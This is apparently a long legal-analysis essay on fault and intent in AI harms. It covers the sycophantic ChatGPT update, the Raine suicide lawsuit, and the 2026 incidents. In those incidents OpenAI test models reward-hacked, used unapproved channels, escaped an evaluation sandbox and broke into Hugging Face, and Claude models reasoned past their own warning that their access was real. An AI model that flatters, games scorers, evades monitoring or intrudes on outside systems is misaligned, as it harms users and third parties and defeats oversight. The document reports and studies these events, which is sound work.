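The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means an answer was wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff examined it separately. In its first explanation, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not sufficiently considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

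An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.6 to 6.3. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4, even though nobody has told the model to flatter or removed the signal that favours honesty.

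OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the A/B tests could not have exposed the problem, because they measured much the same user approval that had caused it.

Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and no tester explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but it did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. It gave more weight to the model's good numbers than to the testers' unease, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

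If someone proved that the update had injured them, this account would support a claim of negligence. OpenAI knew of the hazard, was adding a signal likely to make it worse, and could easily have tested for it. The account would not support a much more serious finding. The manager in the third version of the diet-coach story misread transcripts of a dangerous conversation, whereas OpenAI's testers reported only an odd tone. The company also reversed the update within days. Its account is self-interested, and a court would want the testers' original messages.

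The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI was maximising engagement. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, not how long they stayed or whether they came back. Liking and engagement are probably related, since people tend to return to things they like. But a claimant who says that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent on the chatbot needs evidence of what its managers were aiming for, and the reward signal alone does not provide it.

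### From indifference to intent in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his plans from his family, and offered to help him write a suicide note. The sycophantic update came out two weeks after his death. The suit concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, which his parents say were already too agreeable.

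In October 2025 the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a new version of the suit, the *First Amended Complaint*. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that it changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The lawyers now call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and rely mainly on changes to OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT should behave, which the company has published since May 2024 as the Model Spec.

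The legal claims changed less than the language. The seven listed on the complaint's first page include strict liability and negligence, for both design and failure to warn, but not battery or any other traditional intentional tort. Ostrovsky reports that the family will have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them, which is recklessness in the Restatement's terms. The new theory matters mostly for punitive damages, for which conscious disregard is enough. The family's lawyers may well be able to prove that OpenAI changed its rules on purpose. That would not prove that it wanted Adam to die or was substantially certain that he would, but they don't need to prove either.

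### Three versions of the rules

The passages that the family quotes, together with one rule that Ostrovsky also reports, compare as follows.

| Version | What ChatGPT should do | What it should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | Supply content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts of self-harm |
| Model Spec of May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, and give crisis resources when applicable | "Change or quit the conversation"; encourage or enable self-harm |
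| Model Spec of February 2025 | Show empathy, "gently encourage" users to consider more support when appropriate, and try to prevent imminent harm | "Change or quit the conversation"; normalise harmful behaviour; encourage or enable self-harm |

The family is right that replacing the 2022 instruction to refuse with the May 2024 instruction to keep talking was an important change. A refusal would at least have ended that exchange for someone in Adam's position.

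The family's lawyers overstate the first rule. They say it made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide, but the text they reproduce is about requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A boy's request for a method plainly falls within that, but a message saying that life feels meaningless may not. The lawyers also tend to quote the later rule without its context. In the May 2024 version, the passage that told ChatGPT not to quit the conversation also told it to encourage people to seek support.

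A similar difficulty arises with the family's allegation that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. Ostrovsky describes a new list that left out self-harm, but adds that the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm remained elsewhere in the document. If Ostrovsky is right, OpenAI moved the subject to a section on risky situations but never permitted what ChatGPT allegedly did.

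The family's argument is therefore harder to make than the word "removed" implies. By their own account of the conversations, ChatGPT broke a rule that was in force, so the fault might lie in training that failed to make the model follow its blueprint, rather than in the blueprint itself. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, answers that the rules contradicted each other, because ChatGPT had to continue the conversation and yet not encourage self-harm. "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems," he told Ostrovsky. The rules are not strictly contradictory, since trained counsellors follow both every day, but they are difficult to follow. A developer that gives a model a difficult task involving suicidal teenagers has all the more reason to test whether the model can do it.

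Publishing a rule also does not prove that a model was trained on it. When OpenAI released the Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o, it said it had not yet used the document in its current form, although parts came from instructions it had used in training. The family treats the Model Spec as if it were the chatbot's program. To show that the new rule changed how GPT-4o behaved, it would need the instructions OpenAI gave its raters and engineers.

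Some of the family's other allegations fit negligence or recklessness better than intent. They say that Altman brought the launch forward to beat an event at Google, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They also compare two sets of scores that OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when testers asked a single harmful question, but its score fell to 73.5 percent in longer conversations. Such tests use deliberately difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT failed in real conversations. The family infers from the difference that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single questions, though people talk to it for hours. If so, this was a serious omission.

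It is less clear what OpenAI knew and when. On the day the parents first sued, OpenAI published a statement saying it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but it did not say when it learned this. The family's lawyers accept that OpenAI may have found the problem in testing before the launch or only in the months after it. They allege "on information and belief" that internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024, which means that they think this is true but do not yet have proof. A document showing that managers saw such data before April 2025 would help their case more than any version of the Model Spec.

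They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nothing stopped the conversations. They say OpenAI could interrupt requests for copyrighted material, so it could have interrupted these conversations too. This is probably their best argument about design, because OpenAI already had the tools for the alternative they propose.

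### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said that, to the extent that anything caused it, his misuse and unforeseeable use of the chatbot contributed. It pointed to its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also relied on Section 230.

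OpenAI said that his parents had quoted selectively from his chats. According to the company, the full record showed that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company said he had also told ChatGPT that he had turned to people close to him and got no response. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them, and wrote in *Our approach to mental health litigation* (2025) that it wanted to handle such cases with care and respect.

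If he had been suicidal for years, causation is harder to prove, just as K.G.M.'s home life made it harder to prove in her case, although a substantial factor need not be the only one. The hundred or more referrals are evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time. His parents would reply that a chatbot does not protect a user if it recommends a helpline and then supplies the information anyway.

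The claim that his use was unforeseeable is much weaker. OpenAI had kept written rules for conversations about self-harm since 2022 and had revised them twice. The February 2025 version lists self-harm instructions as an example of harm that ChatGPT could cause by doing what a user asks, so the company cannot easily say that it failed to foresee such conversations. A term forbidding teenagers in crisis to discuss self-harm does not make them less likely to do so.

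Altman has denied chasing engagement. In October 2025 he announced that OpenAI could safely relax restrictions it had introduced because of mental health concerns, and that ChatGPT could again act like a friend for people who wanted that, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". His post, which the family reproduces in the complaint, is a public statement made during a lawsuit. Neither his denial nor the family's claim that engagement was the "primary directive" comes with the internal records needed to test it.

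### The cases now before the courts

Many of the private suits against OpenAI in California are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which lets one judge manage related cases. Four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped file those suits, expects them to join the proceeding.

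States have also begun to sue, starting with Florida on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". It also accuses the company of a "careless introduction" of ChatGPT and of acting "despite knowing the danger". These phrases describe at least two grades of fault. Lawyers often plead several grades at the outset and wait to see which they can prove from the company's documents.

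Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers and long passages of text but filed separately, so judges in nine states, counting Florida, may have to consider many of the same claims. As in New Mexico, the main accusation is that the company called its product safe when it was not. The states also cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence.

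Bernard and Hendrix rightly note that this closely follows the case against Meta, but the evidence so far is weaker against OpenAI. K.G.M.'s lawyers could show a jury what Meta's staff had written about recruiting and retaining children as users. The fullest public account of the sycophancy is still OpenAI's own, which describes a mistake that the company noticed and reversed. The states will need internal documents to prove that OpenAI saw flattery as a way to keep people talking.

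## Who is at fault when a model cheats on a test and harms outsiders?

Most of the people suing over ChatGPT had used it or had lost a relative who did. In July 2026, OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had no part in what the models were doing. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, by all published accounts without anyone telling them to.

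The models were reward hacking. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the models had already worked out how to produce answers without properly solving the exercises. The models broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers pass as properly earned. They pursued a passing score instead of the honest measurement OpenAI wanted. The boat race had the same kind of gap, but there the crashes involved only simulated boats.

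### What OpenAI's staff knew

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the fullest account of who knew what. An outside security company helped check the key findings, but a court would still want the original messages.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw a model communicating through an unapproved channel and models accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They revoked the models' credentials, which suggests they knew the models were responsible, and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later the models were inside Hugging Face's systems.

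OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not recognize the significance of the models' communication. Whether a court may combine what different employees knew is a separate question. Even without the May sightings, the July team had good reason to think that models taking these tests would seize systems they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI can answer that those systems were its own and that the team fixed the fault before restarting.

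OpenAI was slow to learn of the break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. It did not find evidence that its models were involved until 20 July. This is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but it also suggests that the company was not supervising its models well.

OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. This was sensible because filters that block dangerous work would hide what a model can do. The same reason does not apply to monitoring, which only observes. OpenAI already had software that read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but did not run it on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published with the technical report, estimates that the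 company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has improved that system since July, knowing what to look for, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitoring it had at the time would have worked. Even so, the failure to monitor these tests is probably the best evidence of negligence, because OpenAI had already built most of the precaution and it might well have prevented the harm.

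The test itself was another hazard because it included 198 exercises, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some exercises might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that the models discussed with one another. OpenAI reported the count after investigating, so its staff may not have known it in July.

OpenAI's staff certainly knew about reward hacking, which the company had described in its own boat race ten years earlier. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they*, the blogger seldo points to a more specific warning in the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May 2026, which OpenAI employees co-wrote. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 of the secret codes that mark success, but only 120 counted because it had obtained the other 90 through flaws it was not assigned. Taking the wrong route through an exercise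 is very different from attacking another company, so seldo goes too far in concluding that OpenAI itself had said this could happen. However, the events of May to early July narrow that difference considerably.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. This helps explain the models' behaviour, but OpenAI found it by reviewing old records, so it does not show what anyone knew before the break-in.

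### A rare combination

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible exercises, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other models that drew them away from their task. If three independent conditions each had a 10 percent chance of occurring, all three would occur together in one test in a thousand, and a company might reasonably decide not to plan for that.

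These conditions were not independent, though. OpenAI found that models were more likely to join in as exercises got harder and as they worked longer, and a model stuck on an impossible exercise tends to work longer. OpenAI had also chosen or seen each condition. It had trained the model that did most of the damage to be persistent and to work with other models, and its staff had seen the unapproved messages in May. OpenAI may not have expected the combination, but a defendant has to foresee only the general kind of harm, and OpenAI isolated its tests because a model might reach something outside them.

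OpenAI's two accounts differ by one word on whether it should have acted sooner. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The summary's wording goes beyond saying that an earlier response was possible and is much closer to conceding that a reasonable company would have responded, although OpenAI's lawyers would stress the words about hindsight.

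The case for negligence is strong on these facts. Recklessness is arguable, depending on what the people who approved the 7 July restart had been told. There is no published evidence of intent. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its models to escape and carry out such an elaborate plan. They wrote before OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings, but they are probably still right about the attack on Hugging Face.

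### A powerful model or a weak control?

Many people saw the incident as a sign of what AI can do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this autonomously. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, saw it as a reason to ban developing such systems. Though they drew opposite conclusions, both attributed the break-in to the models' capabilities.

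The law professor Kate Klonick, in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), thinks this explanation suits OpenAI. In her view, an ordinary company cut corners and then described its own control failure as a story about remarkable technology, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She does not accuse OpenAI of staging the breach, but she worries that lawmakers who accept the story will require off switches for rogue models. She thinks independent audits, mandatory incident reports and liability to third parties would better address what went wrong.

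Klonick wrote four weeks before the technical report, and the missed warnings and absent monitoring largely support her. Her claim that "someone left the door open" is less fair, because OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment beforehand. The models' abilities also matter to fault. The more capable a developer believes its model to be, the more harm it has to guard against, even if it can say that it had never seen a model do such a thing, and OpenAI was running this test to find out how good the model was at breaking into computers.

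### Who intended the break-in?

If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face by hand, prosecutors would have a straightforward case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that it is an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Another provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result.

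Cohen and colleagues argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off, and with some connection to outside networks, could amount to recklessness under the second provision. It could, but the provision applies recklessness only to the damage and still requires the access to be intentional. It is like a law that covers a burglar who breaks into a house on purpose and recklessly sets it on fire, but not a zookeeper whose recklessness about a cage lock lets a chimpanzee break into the house.

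The model can't supply the missing intent either. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) on 4 August, the day after Cohen and colleagues published their analysis. Amazon had sued over an AI assistant, built into Perplexity's web browser, that shops on Amazon's site when a user asks it to. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that "whoever" in the statute means a person, and that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. The user, whose own browser contacted Amazon's computers, was therefore the one accessing them.

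OpenAI had no outside user to blame. If its models were tools, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for their user, but someone who uses a tool does not necessarily intend everything it does. The court also limited its ruling to Perplexity's design. It did not decide the case of an AI agent that contacts another company's servers without going through a user's device, which is closer to what happened to Hugging Face.

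*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by lawyers at Alston & Bird, considers intent in three situations. Someone who tells an agent to hack a company is guilty in the usual way. Someone who gives a capable agent a vague goal may be liable if a break-in was predictable, especially if they deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, intent is much harder to prove, unless the company behind the agent had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

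OpenAI falls between the second and third situations. It had disabled controls and received warnings, but its staff investigated the June alert and misjudged it. Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but it requires a deliberate effort to avoid learning the truth. Continuing a test out of poor judgment does not meet that standard.

### The 1988 worm

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across a network of university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to do damage and did not direct the program after releasing it.

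*Morris* helps a prosecutor because it shows that a defendant can be liable even if the software acted by itself after he released it, and even if the damage surprised him. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, so he intended the access even though he misjudged the damage. Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI intended the access in its own case.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a judge let a claim proceed over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. Porsche, too, had meant to reach the system it damaged. Both cases would help a prosecutor much more if documents showed that someone at OpenAI knew the models were inside another company's systems and let them continue.

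In June, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases in which people use AI. The order may make prosecutors more willing to test these arguments, but it does not change what they have to prove. A victim can also sue under the hacking statute, but has to show a violation, so Hugging Face would have the same difficulty proving intent.

British law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only to a person who intends to secure unauthorised access. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do this kind of harm. The firm also expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to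 say it could not have foreseen the consequences.

### Suing for negligence

Hugging Face would not have to prove intent in a negligence suit. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the *Amazon* ruling expressly left tort claims open. In California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the models' autonomy as a complete defence. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have watched the test, investigated the May sightings properly, or waited longer before restarting.

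Hugging Face would have difficulty suing for negligence because its losses are likely to be staff time, investigation and repairs. American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was physically damaged. Hugging Face may also not want to sue, given Delangue's public thanks.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Klonick's open door better describes what Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, the day after her article. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic says neither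 company knew the models had internet access.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found that six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents. The chance that any one run would harm an outsider was tiny, but Anthropic was carrying out many runs, and checking the connection before the tests began could have protected them all. Anthropic lists that check and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the harm.

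This looks like ordinary negligence, by Anthropic, Irregular or both. There is less evidence of recklessness than in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI's staff had seen models reach the internet, while Anthropic says its own staff had not noticed this happening. In a letter of 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of the risk, and noted that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months (Casar, 2026). If an employee or contractor did raise the problem, Anthropic's case would look more like OpenAI's.

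Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It revised that view in September, when it also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. After closer study, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and it described them as showing "recklessness". That word describes how the models pursued their task and is not an admission that anyone at Anthropic consciously disregarded a risk.

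A prosecutor might still look to the transcripts for evidence of the model's intent. One model wrote that its next step would be "NOT okay" if the internet it had reached were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. If an employee had written this, it could be strong evidence against the company, because American law can attribute an employee's intent to the company. But a model is not an employee, and if it is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held of Perplexity's assistant, it has no intent to attribute. The note is also uncertain evidence of what the model "believed", and Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about this from the model's own statements.

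### The states' inquiries

State officials soon began asking OpenAI for records that could settle how much it was at fault. In early August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, joined a 15-state demand that the company preserve them, according to *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026). The states also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them safely.

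Alabama Attorney General Marshall issued a subpoena on 24 August. He is investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law, including the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Such a claim avoids the problem of proving intentional access but requires some connection between a security test and Alabama consumers. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". "Complete" is too strong, because OpenAI's report, published two days later, describes alerts that staff investigated and misjudged. According to the announcement, the investigation will also examine OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure its products are safe. Inability could be consistent with negligence or even blameless error, while unwillingness suggests something worse. The subpoenaed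 documents may show which of the two applies.

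## Do regulators have to prove carelessness or intent?

The states investigating OpenAI want documents that would show what its staff knew, but regulators don't always need such evidence. Some rules only require an authority to show what a product did to people, while others require it to show that the company was careless or meant to do what the rule forbids. Legislators have also required companies to look for problems, and a company can breach that duty before anyone is harmed. The same badly trained chatbot could therefore cost its developer millions of euros in Europe and nothing in Texas.

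### When the effect is enough

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially ..." people's behaviour. The technique must also impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking it since 2 August 2025.

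According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulation also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, even though the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require intent. One example is a system that learns to manipulate because training on people's ratings can be "gamed". The Commission cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for this, a paper that did much to establish the word "accident".

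Another of the Commission's examples closely resembles the diet coach. A company intends its well-being chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if the company could reasonably expect some of them to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, even if the company wanted neither the advice nor the harm.

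Liability still requires some fault. An authority need not prove what anyone intended, but it would have to consider foreseeability and precautions, much as a negligence court does. In the chatbot example, the Commission adds that the company had not taken appropriate measures to prevent the harm. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the company took suitable precautions, and so does harm from outside causes that it could not reasonably foresee. The guidelines are non-binding, although in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, Paul, Weiss expects courts to find them persuasive.

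What a company knows can also matter. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again with a harmful objective or effect. The Commission says that a system inadvertently biased against poor people by its training data does not automatically exploit them, but that it does if the company knows the system is discriminating unlawfully and is likely to cause serious harm, and fails to correct it.

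In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can also act without proving intent. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" that they could not reasonably have avoided and that the benefits do not outweigh. Weighing injury against benefits resembles the risk-utility test for product design. In 2023 the FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, not that it had intended to accuse innocent people. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

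The FTC generally cannot seek civil penalties for a company's first unfair practice unless the company also broke a specific rule or order. To obtain a penalty for breaking a rule, the FTC must show that the company had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied" from the circumstances. An unfair objective may therefore lead to an order to change the product but no penalty.

American vehicle safety law depends even less on fault. A manufacturer must repair for free any defect that creates an "unreasonable risk of accidents", however the defect arose. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their driver-assistance software could roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Tesla had designed the cars to do this and knew of no resulting crashes. In December 2023 it recalled about two million more because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to stop drivers misusing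 it, the same gap as in the Key Largo crash. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but still issued the recall. Tesla's remedy was new software in both cases, although the first involved a deliberate choice and the second a failure to restrain careless drivers. A manufacturer's state of mind matters if it knows about a safety defect and doesn't report it promptly.

### Fault and the size of the fine

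Breaking the AI Act's ban on manipulation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €1.4 million.

Under Article 99, authorities must consider "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" when deciding whether to fine a company and how much. They also consider the harm, what the company did to reduce it, and whether the company reported the breach itself. Two developers whose chatbots did identical damage could therefore pay very different fines.

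The wording comes from Article 83 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that article in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). Berlin's data protection authority had fined a property company about €14.5 million over an archive that kept tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court stopped the case because the authority had not attributed the breach to a particular person in the company.

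The Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a company for breaching the GDPR only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The authority does not have to identify the individual at fault, and the company's managers need not have known about the breach. The test is not demanding, because a company is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not realise it was breaking the GDPR.

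The judgment concerns only privacy law, but the Court relied partly on a phrase about intentional or negligent breaches that the AI Act repeats word for word. A company facing a fine under the AI Act will therefore probably argue that the same limit applies. If the limit does apply, an authority could order a blameless developer to withdraw a manipulative system but could not fine the developer.

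### Texas requires intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. Section 552.052 of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence against others or crime. Another section bans systems built with "the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a system's unequal effect on different groups is not enough by itself to prove this intent.

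A rule that requires intent does not cover a careless misspecification, because the developer was aiming at something else. The diet coach's developer trained it to get good ratings, and praising fasting turned out to get them. A developer that never tested the coach on people with eating disorders did not intend it to encourage self-harm. Even the reckless manager, who realised that someone might end up in hospital, left the filter off to avoid annoying customers.

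A developer that deliberately trained the coach to praise fasting has a weaker defense. The Texas rule depends on whether the developer intended the encouragement, so it would not help to say that nobody wanted the user to collapse. The developer would probably argue instead that fasting is not "physical self-harm", which is plausible if the user skipped breakfast but not if they stopped eating altogether.

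The drafters wanted this narrow scope. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* objected that American law can treat a practice as discriminatory even if a company provably did not intend to discriminate. The technology industry also called the bill too broad and burdensome, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). In March 2025 Capriglione introduced a replacement that required intent. It also dropped the requirement that private companies carry out impact assessments, as MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* reports.

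Capriglione told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that he wanted to stop businesses from knowingly deploying harmful systems. He said in IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* that companies that tried in good faith to comply should not face major fines for unexpected violations. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, who testified for the bill, told the Tribune that its goal was "compliance rather than punishment" and that it would protect companies from a flood of lawsuits.

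The final text is narrower than Capriglione's explanation. A company that knows its coach encourages starvation, and keeps selling it because it is popular, is knowingly deploying a harmful system, but it may not "intentionally aim" to encourage self-harm, a phrase the Act does not define. The sponsors' statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) also mentions testimony about systems that "may inadvertently" compromise privacy or perpetuate bias. The bans on private companies mostly do not cover such inadvertent harms.

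The Texas statute gives companies further protection. The attorney general must give them 60 days to cure a violation before suing, and cannot sue if they cure it and document the changes. A defendant also avoids liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. The Act also presumes that defendants used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although none of its bans on AI systems requires reasonable care. The presumption is probably left over from the first bill.

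The attorney general does have broad powers to investigate. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that a single complaint is enough for the attorney general to demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance measures and known limitations. They expect many companies to face investigation but few to face punishment. They advise companies to record what they intend their systems to do, so that they can rebut claims of bad intent. Such a record is useful evidence if written before release, but a statement of good intentions is easy to write.

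Individuals cannot sue under the Act. Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked its focus on real harms but told the Tribune that it would have "teeth" only if it allowed private lawsuits. Texans can still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove their case without the attorney general's powers.

### Colorado gives up its duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act took the approach that Texas rejected. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to assess those systems every year. But legislators repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

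Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about people. It mainly requires disclosure and record-keeping, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that companies get 60 days to correct a curable violation, but not if it is known or repeated. So a company's knowledge still counts against it, though carelessness in designing the system no longer breaches the AI law in itself.

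Other state laws may face federal challenges. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must still comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

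### California removes an excuse

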